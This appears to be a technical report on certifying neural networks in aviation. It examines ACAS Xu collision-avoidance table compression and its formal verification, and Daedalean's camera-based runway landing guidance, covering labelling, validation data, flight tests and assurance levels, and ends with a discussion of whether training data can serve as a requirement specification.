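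Suppose two companies produce identical networks for the cleared-altitude display, one using written labelling instructions and the other letting its labellers decide for themselves. An assessor who looks only at the installed network must reach the same verdict on both. The FAA has a good reason to favour that result, since only the network is installed on the aircraft and a careful process can still produce a poor model. But if the second company's labellers treated "expect" as a clearance, the test labels probably contain the same mistake, and the network will score well despite it. A reviewer can find such an error in the first company's instructions before training begins. Evaluating the finished model is therefore the better check on Correctness, while records of the data process give reviewers more evidence about Intent.

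The standard could accommodate both kinds of evidence, and publishing it would settle much of the vocabulary. Publication alone would not require either authority to accept the other's approvals. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that the FAA and EASA formally recognise the standard, run joint pilot projects and accept each other's findings under the existing US-EU safety agreement. Until then, a company that wants to sell the display in both markets should expect to document its ODD and labelling process for EASA, and to show the FAA separately how the installed network performs.

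## A collision avoidance network that copies a known table

The Collins network that recommends a cruising altitude replaces an algorithm, so engineers can calculate the right answer for any input. They can also determine the right answer for a collision avoidance network, where an error could kill people. The ACAS X family of systems detects an approaching aircraft and advises a manoeuvre. Its designers calculate the advice in advance and store it in a large table, so a neural network that copies the table has a complete reference before training starts. If an applicant can show Intent for any learned component, it should be easiest to do so for this one.

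### How designers compute the table

ACAS Xa is the version for airliners and ACAS Xu the version for drones. The designers begin with a model of an encounter, which gives the probability that situation *s* will turn into situation *s*′ after action *a*. They also choose a cost *c* for each thing they want to avoid, such as a near collision or an unnecessary alert. A computer then works backwards from the end of the encounter, a method called dynamic programming, and gives every action in every situation a score:

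*Q*(*s*, *a*) = −*c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where the sum runs over the possible next situations and the maximum over the next actions *a*′. In flight, the system looks up the present situation and selects the action with the highest score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 10,000 for a near collision and 1 for an alert. In a given situation, the chance of a near collision is 2 in 10,000 if the system stays silent and 0.5 in 10,000 if it alerts. The expected penalty is 2 for staying silent and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for alerting, so the system will alert.

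*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the ACAS Xu table for turns. The table has seven inputs: the distance from the drone to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible outputs are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second).

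The table stores five scores for each of 120 million points on a grid of inputs, so it holds 600 million numbers and takes up more than 2 gigabytes. The designers had already made it 180 times smaller by removing points where the scores vary smoothly. To fit on older certified avionics, it would have to be smaller than about 120 megabytes, and certifying new computer hardware is slow and expensive.

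### Copying the table

The first network had about 600,000 weights and took up 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table's size. Trained with an ordinary squared-error loss, it preserved only 72 to 74 per cent of the turning advisories, because the best and second-best scores are often close and a small error can swap them. A loss that more heavily penalised errors in the direction of a swap raised the figure to between 90 and 94 per cent. With this loss, the network chose a different advisory from the table at 2.02 per cent of points across the whole grid.

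This network was 50 times slower than the table. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Only one runs at a time. Each takes the five remaining inputs and has five outputs and six hidden layers of 45 neurons.

At first, the small networks were trained to copy the wrong function. ACAS Xu adjusts the table's scores before using them, for example to discourage ending a strong turn early. The networks had learned the unadjusted advisories, with exaggerated gaps between the best score and the rest, so the adjustments often failed to change their output. In ten million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues found that a version of the networks reversed the direction of its advice in 4.35 per cent of cases, compared with 2.70 per cent for the table. Training on the adjusted advisories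 reduced the networks' figure to 3.14 per cent. The networks needed to copy the table together with its adjustments, and a requirement to "match the table" would have left the adjustments out.

### Checking the copy point by point

Labels for this network take almost no effort to produce, because an engineer can read as many as needed from the table. No labeller has to interpret an instruction, as the controllers labelling radio recordings would. The network is a surrogate model, so EASA allows its test data to come wholly from the high-fidelity model that it imitates. This is reasonable because the surrogate is required to match that model, and recordings of real flights would supply inputs but no better labels. Testing on such data cannot show that the high-fidelity model itself is correct.

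Engineers can also compare the network with the table at every point instead of sampling. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for five of the small networks. The networks agreed with the tables at 92 to 99 per cent of the points marked "clear of conflict", but at only 57 to 70 per cent of those that call for a turn. Some of the mismatch probably comes from different versions of the tables, since this study used five tables of nearly 90 million points each and Julian's team had 120 million points in all. Even so, most points need no manoeuvre, so a network can score well overall while often giving the wrong advice where the table calls for a turn.

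Comparing the network with the table at every grid point covers every possible input only if the system rounds its measurements to the nearest point, as it does with the table. If the network receives unrounded measurements, the comparison does not check its behaviour between the points.

Comparing only the chosen advisory can also mislead. Because sensors are imperfect, ACAS Xu averages the scores over several positions where the intruder might be. Suppose there are two equally likely positions, with these scores for turning left and right:

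| Source of scores | Position 1 (left, right) | Position 2 (left, right) | Average (left, right) | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | −1, −2 | −10, −4 | −5.5, −3 | Right |
| Network | −1, −9 | −10, −8 | −5.5, −8.5 | Left |

The network and the table both rate left best at the first position and right best at the second. But once the system averages the scores, the network turns the aircraft the opposite way from the table. The requirement must therefore limit errors in the scores as well as in the advisories.

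### Proofs about regions of input

Formal methods can check how the networks behave between grid points. The networks use neurons that pass on their input unless it is negative, in which case they output zero. Once an engineer fixes which neurons are passing on their input, the network becomes a linear function, and standard software can work out whether any input in a region breaks a stated property. This is difficult because the version of the networks that most researchers use has 300 neurons, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations to consider.

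Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced a method that considers the two cases for a neuron separately only when it must. One property they proved was that, for a specified range of situations with the intruder directly ahead, the network never outputs "clear of conflict". Proving this for all 42 networks on which they tested it took just under eight hours. The proof covers every input in the range, including those between grid points, which no number of test flights could do. However, they acknowledged that it was not a full guarantee, because it relied on floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors.

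Two of the properties failed. The first stated that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The method found violations in 35 networks, but the engineers later decided that the property was wrong and the behaviour acceptable, because the system favours continuing its previous advisory. The second stated that after a weak left turn, with a large vertical separation, the network should either continue the turn or output "clear of conflict". In the counterexample, a network departed from the table, so the engineers decided that the network was wrong and planned to retrain it.

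These proofs are now routine. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for 186 combinations of property and network from the same set. Three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and refuting 47. *Reluplex* averaged 2.7 hours per network for one of the properties and ran out of time on four networks. The most successful newer tools calculate bounds on each neuron's value over a whole region, and divide the problem into smaller parts where the bounds are too loose. Rounding still affects results. Across the whole competition, some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another, so an applicant would have to repeat the check on the aircraft's own hardware.

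Each of these proofs concerns a single output, but whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a series of outputs and on how the aircraft move in between. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki, 2026) reports on a separate competition for such closed-loop problems, in which the tools analyse the network together with the system it controls.

### The Safety Net

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, de Grancey and colleagues, 2021) explores a hybrid design, called a Safety Net, that removes the network's errors instead of limiting them. Engineers compare the network with the table at every grid point and store the table's answer wherever the two differ. In flight, conventional software first checks these stored corrections for the current situation and uses the network only if there is no match. If the system also rounds its inputs to the grid, the combination reproduces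 the table exactly, and the applicant can show this by exhaustive comparison without explaining the network's weights.

At the first network's error rate of 2.02 per cent, engineers would have to store corrections for about 2.4 million points. Four bytes can hold a point's position and its correct advisory, which makes about 10 megabytes in total. If the system needs all five scores for averaging, each point takes another 20 bytes and the total rises to 58 megabytes. Boniol and colleagues cite 65 megabytes or more for each table they studied.

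They also describe an alternative that needs no learning. A binary decision diagram stores the table as a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs and merges branches that lead to the same answers. This reduced each table from 944 megabytes to less than 3 without changing any advisory. However, the diagrams omit the scores, so they work for only one intruder at a time, and adding the scores would make them much larger. There is still a reason to use networks on a drone that must avoid several aircraft, but the case for them is weak with a single intruder, because the diagrams are exact and also small and fast.

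### The DLR framework applied to PYCASX

An applicant must describe the conditions in which the system will operate, even when the network copies a known table. A German Aerospace Center study by Werner turns EASA's objectives for this description into a five-step procedure. Its test case was PYCASX, a Python research system with two learned constituents. VCAS advises climbs and descents, and HCAS advises turns.

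1. The developer writes the concept of operations. PYCASX is a last resort against mid-air collisions in European class C airspace, and both aircraft must broadcast their positions. The pilots check that they can follow an advisory safely before doing so.
2. The developer lists the conditions of the operational domain (OD) in a table and marks each as included or excluded. For PYCASX, the table includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, airspeeds up to 600 knots and aircraft that can turn at 3 degrees a second or faster. It excludes adverse weather.
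3. The developer divides the system into functions. PYCASX detects other aircraft, decides whether a collision is imminent and what to advise, and informs the pilots. Only the choice of the best advisory uses learned components.
4. The developer derives an operational design domain (ODD) for each constituent. VCAS needs the difference in altitude between the aircraft, not the altitude itself. Two aircraft that approach each other at 5,000 feet a minute each, over at most a minute, can start 10,000 feet apart, so the range is 10,000 feet either way.
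5. The developer selects the model's input features and architecture, taking account of the ODD, the type of data, the requirements and the function. Werner gives general guidance for this step but does not work it through for PYCASX.

The resulting ODD for HCAS has 16 parameters, whereas the MLEAP Consortium's ODD for ACAS Xu has six. Most of the extra parameters are not inputs to the network. They include the type of aircraft and how quickly it can turn, which affect whether an advisory will work. A helicopter and an airliner could produce the same six inputs but need different advice. The longer list is therefore useful mainly as a record of the assumptions behind the table.

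By Werner's count, the framework fully met eight of the eleven requirements taken from EASA's objectives and partly met the other three. The framework's developers made this assessment themselves, and it omits two architecture objectives that the fifth step was meant to support. The ODD also lacks most of the distributions that EASA requires, because they depend on data that nobody had yet collected.

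A more basic limit is that the tabular format cannot express conditions that depend on one another or change over time. Werner leaves this to future extensions of the format, and also recommends trying the framework on a function that relies more on data and has no existing standards.

### The costs and the encounter model

Pagetti's (2023) presentation on ACAS Xu gives the system's intended function as "the intruder should not enter in the ownship envelope", where the ownship is the aircraft that carries the system. A perfect copy of the table fulfils this function only as well as the table does, and the table depends on the costs its designers chose. In the earlier example, raising the cost of an alert from 1 to 2 gives the alert an expected cost of 2.5 while silence stays at 2, so the system would no longer alert. A network could copy either table equally well and pass the same tests.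 To choose between the tables, someone has to decide how many unnecessary turns pilots and controllers should accept to prevent one near collision.

The designers of ACAS Xu found a fault of this kind in their table. It often ended an alert before the danger had passed and then issued another in the same encounter, so they revised the scores. A network that matched the old table at every point would have reproduced the fault and still passed an exhaustive comparison with the table.

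A network that departs from the table can come closer to what the table's designers wanted. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the first network of Julian and colleagues had 1.27 near collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.55 for the table, even though it disagreed with the table at some points. They attribute the improvement to smoother behaviour between grid points. In a later test against the revised table, the final set of small networks had almost the same rate of near collisions as the table, 1.45 per 10,000 compared with 1.47. The networks alerted less often and interrupted fewer alerts, but reversed their advice more often. Deciding which is better requires the same judgement about how much each outcome matters. A Safety Net that restores the table's answer everywhere avoids that decision but may discard improvements.

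These results hold only for traffic that resembles the simulated encounters. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, adapted an American encounter model to European conditions before European tests of a change to ACAS Xa. According to the *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, the simulations covered encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. Simulating that many hours makes the estimates precise, but it cannot reveal a type of encounter that the model leaves out. A single assumption can also make a large difference. The ODD of PYCASX sets the pilot's reaction time to zero, in line with earlier research. If a pilot takes five seconds to respond, two aircraft closing vertically at 10,000 feet a minute lose 833 feet of separation in that time.

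Designers can use formal properties to check the table itself. Boniol and colleagues tested the ten properties from *Reluplex* on their exact diagrams and found that four failed for at least one table. This may conflict with the earlier proofs less than it seems to. Two of the four properties concern scores, which the diagrams omit, so the researchers cannot have tested them in their original form. Of the other two, Katz and colleagues had proved one for only a single network and had not settled the other. But a violation in the table still needs an explanation. When an intruder is distant and slow, a pilot may want an avoiding turn to end at once, while a controller may prefer the aircraft to hold its new course. The designers would have to ask both, and then change either the property or the costs.

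## A landing guidance network that learns from labelled images

Daedalean's Visual Landing System uses two neural networks to find a runway in a camera image. Engineers can look up the right answers for ACAS Xu in a table, but no such table exists for camera images, so a person looks at the real training images and supplies the right answers.

EASA and Daedalean studied this system in their first joint project, which ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and produced the W-shaped process. In a second project, which ended in May 2021, they studied a network that spots other aircraft. EASA also uses the landing system as a worked example in Issue 02. The FAA and Daedalean carried out a separate year-long study, and *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the requirements, the data and the flight tests.

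### From a photograph to a position

The system is for small private aircraft landing in daylight and clear weather. Its only external sensor is a forward-looking camera, so it can still give guidance if satellite navigation fails. It works in four steps:

1. The camera takes a 12-megapixel image six times a second.
2. The first network, the runway detector, draws a box around each runway it finds. Conventional software follows the boxes from one image to the next, and the pilot selects a runway.
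3. Software cuts out the area around the selected runway and shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels. The second network, the runway extractor, estimates six quantities that describe the runway's outline, such as the point where its two sides would meet if they continued to the horizon.
4. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position relative to the runway and smooths the result over time. A display then shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct descent path.

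The fourth step needs the runway's real width, because a wide runway far away looks the same as a narrow one nearby. If the near end of the runway has width *w* and spans a small angle α in the image, its distance is roughly *d* = *w*/α. The aircraft's height is *d* tan θ, where θ is the angle at which it looks down on the runway. The width comes from a database. If the entry is 5 per cent too small, the calculated distance and height are also 5 per cent too small, but θ is unaffected. In a test flight with this kind of fault, the system slightly underestimated distance and height, while the angle stayed within 0.3 degrees of the satellite measurement.

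### The written requirements

One of the system's functions is "to provide guidance to land on a runway". Daedalean's engineers divide it into smaller functions, one of which is to compute the runway's geometry from the cropped image. They assign this to the runway extractor, which "shall output runway geometry corresponding to a runway within the image". Further requirements set the conditions under which it must do this. The table compares the whole system's operating limits with Balduzzi and colleagues' sample requirements for the extractor.

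| Condition | Whole system | Runway extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to runway | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles | The same |
| Height | 100 to 2,300 feet | The same |
| Angle above the runway | 2.5 to 8 degrees | The same |
| Light | Sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon | Image brightness between 30 and 140 |
| Visibility | At least 4 kilometres | Contrast between 25 and 95, sharpness above 4.5 |
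| View of the runway | Fully visible to the camera | Completely visible in the image |

In EASA's terms, the middle column belongs to the operational domain (OD) and the right-hand column to the operational design domain (ODD). The descriptions of light and visibility differ most between the two columns, because a pilot can judge whether the sun is up, but the network receives only pixels.

The ranges also show why EASA asks applicants to record how parameters depend on one another. The engineers measure the angle from a point 150 feet beyond the start of the runway. At the maximum distance of two nautical miles, or 12,152 feet, an aircraft at the maximum angle of 8° is therefore 12,302 × tan 8° = 1,729 feet high over level ground. Heights between 1,729 and 2,300 feet are within the height range but cannot occur within the other limits. An engineer who counted cells without noticing this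 would look for images that no aircraft within those limits can take.

None of the sample requirements limits the extractor's error. Balduzzi and colleagues list seven kinds of target for the whole system, including guidance precision at different stages of the approach and false detections per flight hour, but publish no values. They say that confidentiality and the project's limited scope prevented a full certification exercise. EASA acknowledges that neither its first project with Daedalean nor the FAA study captured the complete requirements, and says those requirements would be central to a real assessment.

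The missing accuracy figure would have to vary with distance. The system measures deviation from the descent path as an angle from a point one kilometre beyond the start of the runway. An error of 0.3 degrees is about 49 feet of height at one nautical mile and 27 feet at 0.3 nautical miles. At 0.3 nautical miles, an aircraft on a three-degree approach is only about 100 feet up, so the 27-foot error may be more dangerous than the 49-foot error farther out.

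Availability also needs a figure, which engineers must translate into a limit on how often the network misses a runway in a single image. That limit depends on whether the misses are independent. Suppose the chance of missing a visible runway throughout a given two seconds must stay below 1 in 100,000, and the camera takes 12 images in that time. If the network misses a runway with probability *q* in each image, and the misses are independent, the requirement is *q*¹² < 0.00001, which allows *q* to be as high as 38 per cent. But successive images are nearly identical. If all six images from the same second succeed or fail together, and the two seconds are independent of each other, the requirement becomes *q*² < 0.00001, and *q* must be below about 0.3 per cent, less than a hundredth of the first limit.

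The written requirements are clearer about what the system should do outside its operating conditions. Guidance stops when the aircraft leaves those conditions. In EASA's example, the system also disables its output when it detects unfamiliar input or estimates a high uncertainty. One monitor uses conventional software to check image properties such as brightness and sharpness. A second monitor uses the extractor itself, which consists of four networks trained from different starting weights. This monitor combines each network's estimate of its own uncertainty with the disagreement among the four answers.

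### What the labels decide

Daedalean's development team sends its annotators a list of landing sequences and instructions for labelling them. The annotators mark the runway in each image, in EASA's example by its four corners. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, a trained annotator needs about 20 seconds per image, so labelling more than 200,000 real images took at least 1,100 hours. Software calculates the labels for both networks from the same marks, so a misplaced corner can affect both.

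Written requirements partly define what counts as a runway. A runway must have a hard surface, be "fairly maintained", and have clearly visible centreline and designation markings. The system must not mistake a taxiway, an access road or a closed runway for one. Annotators can apply most of this directly, but they have to judge how much faded paint or grass in the cracks "fairly maintained" allows. If they label a neglected runway as a runway, the network learns to offer similar ones to pilots.

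Annotators can also have to decide where to mark a corner. Balduzzi and colleagues show an image in which trees hide the runway's corners. This is one reason why the extractor outputs six quantities describing the outline instead of four corners, but annotators still have to choose whether to mark the nearest visible pavement, extend the runway's sides to estimate where the hidden corners lie, or leave the image out. Suppose trees hide the first 60 metres. A network trained on the nearest visible pavement will tend to report the runway as 60 metres too far away, while one trained on estimated corners is trained to report the distance to the true end. If annotators leave such images out, nobody has decided what the network should output for them.

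The requirement that the runway be "completely visible" might exclude these images, or it might only require the whole runway to be within the frame. Daedalean may well have settled this in its instructions to annotators, which Balduzzi and colleagues do not reproduce. The decision affects the guidance a pilot receives, so it should also appear in the functional requirements.

Runways with a displaced threshold pose a harder problem. On these runways, the permitted landing area starts well after the pavement does, for example because of obstacles on the approach. The study's glossary defines the threshold as the end of the runway closest to the aircraft, which an annotator could take to mean the end of the pavement. If the landing area starts 300 metres later, guidance to the end of the pavement would put an aircraft on a three-degree approach about 52 feet too low, even if every label were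 accurate to the pixel and the network reproduced it perfectly.

Engineers can check some of this independently by using a satellite navigation track and the runway's surveyed coordinates to calculate where the runway's corners should appear in an image. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend comparing annotations with such tracks, which can reveal that an annotator consistently marks corners too far to the left. The comparison cannot show whether the survey should have measured the end of the pavement or the displaced threshold.

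The development team also inspects the finished labels, following an international standard for sampling manufactured goods. An inspector checks a small random sample and accepts or rejects the whole batch, without correcting individual labels. This keeps the people who produce the data separate from those who use it. Sampling works less well for rare cases. If one image in 1,000 has a hidden corner and the inspector checks 200 images, the sample has an 82 per cent chance of containing none. An inspector who finds one needs a written rule to decide whether its label is wrong.

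Sometimes the network's output reveals a bad label. When the researchers examined the images with the largest errors, they found one in which the network had outlined the runway correctly and the annotator had not. They recognised the mistake because they knew what a runway looks like and did not treat the label as final. However, they found it only because the output differed greatly from the label, and they would have missed it if the network had learned the annotator's mistake.

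The labels also don't specify which parts of the image the network may use. It could rely on the lights beside the runway or on the surrounding landscape and still give the right answers in training. To see which parts it used, the researchers blurred one small square of the image at a time and measured how far the calculated position moved. The runway's corners and edges and the horizon mattered most. On an approach to Buochs in Switzerland, the surroundings became more important as the aircraft got closer. None of the sample requirements forbids using the surroundings, but a network that relies on those of a familiar airfield may do worse elsewhere.

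### Familiar and unfamiliar runways

The images came from 14 airports in Europe and the United States. The developers added more than 30,000 synthetic images, used about 85 per cent of the total for training, and produced about 100 million training samples by cropping, rotating and otherwise altering the pictures. They kept several validation data sets of about 2,000 images each. One contained randomly chosen images from the same flights as the training data, three contained whole approaches left out of training, and one contained runways that did not appear in the training data.

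Balduzzi and colleagues give sample results from part-way through training. The table shows the error in one of the extractor's six outputs, the distance in the image between the near end of the runway and the point where its sides would meet. The last column shows how often the error was within the standard deviation estimated by the network. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the estimates are right, this should be about 68 per cent.

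| Validation data set | Median error (pixels) | 95th percentile (pixels) | Within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Approaches at Buochs | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Approaches in Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Approaches at Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Unseen runways | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The median error on unseen runways was more than ten times that on random images. The network's uncertainty estimates were also too low on unseen runways, and one of the monitors uses those estimates to determine when to switch the guidance off. Further training could change these figures, but the researchers also found larger and more biased errors on unseen runways in a later comparison. They conclude that the network had memorised some features of the runways in its training data.

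The written ODD does not distinguish between runways the network was trained on and those it was not. A runway outside the training data, one nautical mile away in bright sunshine, meets every condition in the table of requirements. Daedalean could collect images of more runways or limit approval to a list of tested ones. The second option would be easy, since the system already needs a database entry for each runway, but pilots could then use the system at fewer places.

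The developers rotated training images at random so that the network would cope with a banked aircraft, but this caused another error. Real aircraft usually approach with their wings level, so the training data no longer matched the mix of level and banked approaches in real flights. On wings-level images, the network made slightly biased estimates of the vertical position of the point where the runway's sides appear to meet.

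The researchers also checked coverage and concluded that their data were not complete enough. They had few steep approaches from far to one side, and few images taken close to the runway with the aircraft pointing well away from it, because both manoeuvres are dangerous to fly. They also needed more images taken in bad weather and more runways wider than 50 metres.

They had no test data set because the system was still in its design phase and a suitable set would have taken too much time and money, so they used the validation data sets instead. In EASA's example, a real applicant should have one group create the training and validation data sets and another create the test data set, which the developers cannot access. EASA also warns against splitting the data so that the test set contains only runways the network has trained on.

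### Eighteen approaches in Florida

On 31 March 2021, Daedalean tested the system on a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing. Balduzzi and colleagues report eighteen approaches over two flights, with FAA staff invited aboard to judge whether the display outlined the correct runway and gave reasonable guidance. The pilot flew normal approaches, steep ones and some with deliberate sharp turns. Some runways had appeared in the training data, but two at Vero Beach had not.

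On the first approach, the system began giving guidance at about 1.9 nautical miles and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the satellite measurement for most of the descent. The researchers assumed the satellite position could be wrong by ten metres. At 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, ten metres corresponds to 0.37 degrees, so the comparison cannot confirm an accuracy of 0.3 degrees there.

The sharp turns made the system briefly lose the runway. The researchers attribute these losses to a slow prototype computer, which ran the detector only once every 1.4 seconds. At one of the unfamiliar Vero Beach runways, the system worked on two approaches and gave no guidance on two others. On those two, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system failed to lock on to the intended one. The written operating concept requires a pilot or another system to choose between parallel runways. Giving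 no guidance was therefore safer than risking guidance to the wrong runway, though it left the pilot without help.

Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges that resembled the ends of a runway. This is a clear failure of Correctness. Although the requirements mention taxiways and roads but not rivers, no reasonable reading of "runway" includes a river. In the intended design, a detection must also match a runway in the database, which limits such mistakes to places near a real runway.

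On the evening flight, the system detected the runway at shorter distances as the light faded, from about 1.4 nautical miles down to just over one. FAA pilots reported that they could see the runway in conditions where the system did not detect it. The operating limits define visibility by what a human observer can see, but the camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of five milliseconds. On the final landing, in light well below the permitted level, the system did not engage, which is acceptable under its operating concept.

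The flights were useful for finding faults but too few to establish a failure rate. Even if eighteen independent approaches had produced no faults, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 15 per cent. The monitor for unfamiliar input was also switched off because the developers had not finished it.

### Assurance levels for display and autopilot

The required assurance level depends on whether a pilot or an autopilot acts on the guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues classify undetected wrong guidance as a major failure when a pilot is watching the runway, and assign the guidance function level C. If an autopilot follows the same guidance and nothing else checks it, the aircraft could fly into the ground, so they classify the failure as catastrophic and assign level A. Runway detection stays at level D in both cases because the aircraft uses another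 landing method if no runway is found.

EASA is more cautious about the display, and its example assumes that even this advisory version could contribute to hazardous failures, which correspond to level B. EASA will at first accept level C for learned components but not level B, so the level assigned decides whether the project can go ahead. An applicant would need to show that a pilot following a convincing but wrong display would notice the error in time. That evidence would come from trials with pilots, and a lower error rate on labelled images could not replace it.

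### The special condition and the first projects

EASA can apply its concept paper to a particular aircraft through a special condition, an additional requirement for a design with novel features that the existing rules do not adequately cover. Monzon Diaz describes the special condition for machine learning, SC-AI-01, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*. It supplements two European specifications for small aeroplanes, CS 23.2500 and CS 23.2510, which cover whether systems work as intended and how they may fail. To comply, the applicant must use EASA's guidance for Level 1 systems, which also covers explaining the system's output to people and assessing its ethical effects. The special condition is a temporary measure until EASA has formal rules on AI.

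Under the special condition, Daedalean, as the applicant, would have to complete the landing system example in the concept paper. It would need to fill in the missing accuracy requirements, trace the ODD to the operating limits, and collect a test data set. The special condition does not supply the missing numbers, so Daedalean would have to propose them and persuade EASA that they are adequate.

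Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reports that Daedalean was also working with the avionics maker Avidyne on commercial pilot assistance systems for existing small aircraft and helicopters. According to Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, the first approvals might be for runway overrun alerting, which warns a crew that the aircraft may run off the end of the runway, and then for traffic detection, both within 12 months. In CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said that a traffic detection system could be certified early in 2026. He also said that EASA was updating its special conditions for large aeroplanes, and that the safety assessment of the traffic system would continue once it was in service.

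These were forecasts, and trade coverage from autumn 2026 did not confirm either certification. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, a report from EASA's AI conference in Cologne, describes demonstrations but names no certified system. The forecasts also do not include assurance levels or state the systems' intended functions in the form an applicant would submit.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) contains a research version of such a statement for traffic detection. The system detects "airborne objects such as fixed-wing aircraft, rotorcraft and drones" in camera images, then tracks and classifies each one. It supplements existing collision avoidance equipment and can find aircraft that carry no compatible transmitter. The operating conditions include daylight, clear weather and a minimum height of 300 feet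 above the ground.

The words "such as" leave the list open. A pilot would want a warning about a hot-air balloon, but whether the network gives one depends on whether annotators marked balloons in the training images. The output also needs a written rule. In one example from Cima and colleagues, the network assigns a probability of 0.45 to an aeroplane, 0.45 to a helicopter and 0.10 to no object. If the software shows only categories with a probability above 0.5, the pilot sees nothing, even though the combined probability of an aircraft is 0.90. A requirement to display any probable aircraft, whatever its type, would prevent this, and an engineer can write it without collecting more images.

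## Can data state what a component is meant to do?

If the marks annotators make on training images determine whether a traffic detection network warns of a hot-air balloon, those images serve as part of the requirement. They can count as part of the defined intended behaviour only if a record that includes them can satisfy Intent, which requires the record to be correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.

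Certification specialists disagree about whether data can state what a component is meant to do. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), by a working group of the DEEL research project, holds that "the dataset must be considered as a part of the system specification". Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, similarly describe the data as the "low-level requirement layer". Alwyn Goodloe, a NASA researcher, is more sceptical and argues that when a large data set is the only specification, engineers have no "actionable spec" to check the component against in flight.

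### A record of sentences and examples

The argument for using data starts from the difficulty of defining concepts in words. In the DEEL white paper's example, engineers require a car's camera system to detect pedestrians. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. The engineers change the word to "person", which the dictionary defines as a "human", but a human is no easier to recognise in a grid of pixels. Each definition replaces one word with another, never with something a program can measure. The working group acknowledges that every non-mathematical definition has this weakness. It causes more trouble in machine learning because engineers use machine learning where the gap between the concept and the sensor data is widest.

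"Runway" has the same problem. Daedalean's requirements call for a runway to be "fairly maintained", and a set of photographs that pilots have sorted into acceptable and unacceptable runways would clarify that phrase much more than another adjective would. Inspectors of metal castings already do something similar when they compare an X-ray of a part with standard reference images.

An applicant could therefore offer a record with four parts. The functional requirements state what the component must output, and the ODD states the conditions in which it must do so. The labelling rules specify how to label ambiguous cases, and a representative data set shows how the rules apply in practice. Pilots and engineers then review all four parts and confirm that they are correct and complete.

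The overarching properties do not forbid using data to record what a component is meant to do, because written requirements are only the typical form of that record. The DEEL working group adds that the data set must meet the same standards as any other requirement, including correctness, completeness and consistency. Representativeness contributes to completeness, since a common situation missing from the data may also be missing from the record.

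In their 2023 report, Paul and colleagues liken low-level requirements to the development data, but in their 2026 report they follow the FAA and liken them to the algorithm that the network has learned. The earlier analogy suits Intent better. Intent involves comparing a record with a need, so the record has to exist before the component does.

### Two detectors that fit the same data

A data set gives the right answer only for the inputs it contains. Suppose a simple runway detector can use two features of an image, a long straight strip of pavement and white runway markings. Detector A looks only for the strip and Detector B only for the markings. In the 10,000 test images, every runway has both features and every scene without a runway has neither.

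| Strip | Markings | Label in the data | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Runway | Runway | Runway |
| No | No | No runway | No runway | No runway |
| Yes | No | None | Runway | No runway |
| No | Yes | None | No runway | Runway |

Both detectors score 100 per cent on the data, but they disagree elsewhere. A reports a runway over a straight motorway, and B does not. B misses a runway whose markings are covered by snow, while A finds it. The data show the correct answer for only two of the four combinations of features, so four different rules fit the data perfectly. With five features that always occur together, the data show the correct answer for only two of 32 combinations, and more than a billion rules (2³⁰) fit equally well.

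The unsettled combinations are probably rare, because the test images include none. If the images are independent draws from real operation, agreement on all 10,000 gives 95 per cent confidence that the detectors disagree on fewer than 0.03 per cent of images. That limit is useful, but a camera that takes six images a second produces 21,600 an hour, so it still allows about six disagreements an hour. These would probably occur close together, because a motorway stays in view for more than one image. The limit does not hold on a route where motorways appear more often than in the test images.

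Real networks behave like this too. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data. Those models may behave very differently on other data. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number used to generate the starting weights and other random elements of training. On ordinary test images the classifiers averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

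Despite their equal scores, two of the classifiers also gave different answers, on average, for 16 per cent of the ordinary images and for 51 per cent of a second collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

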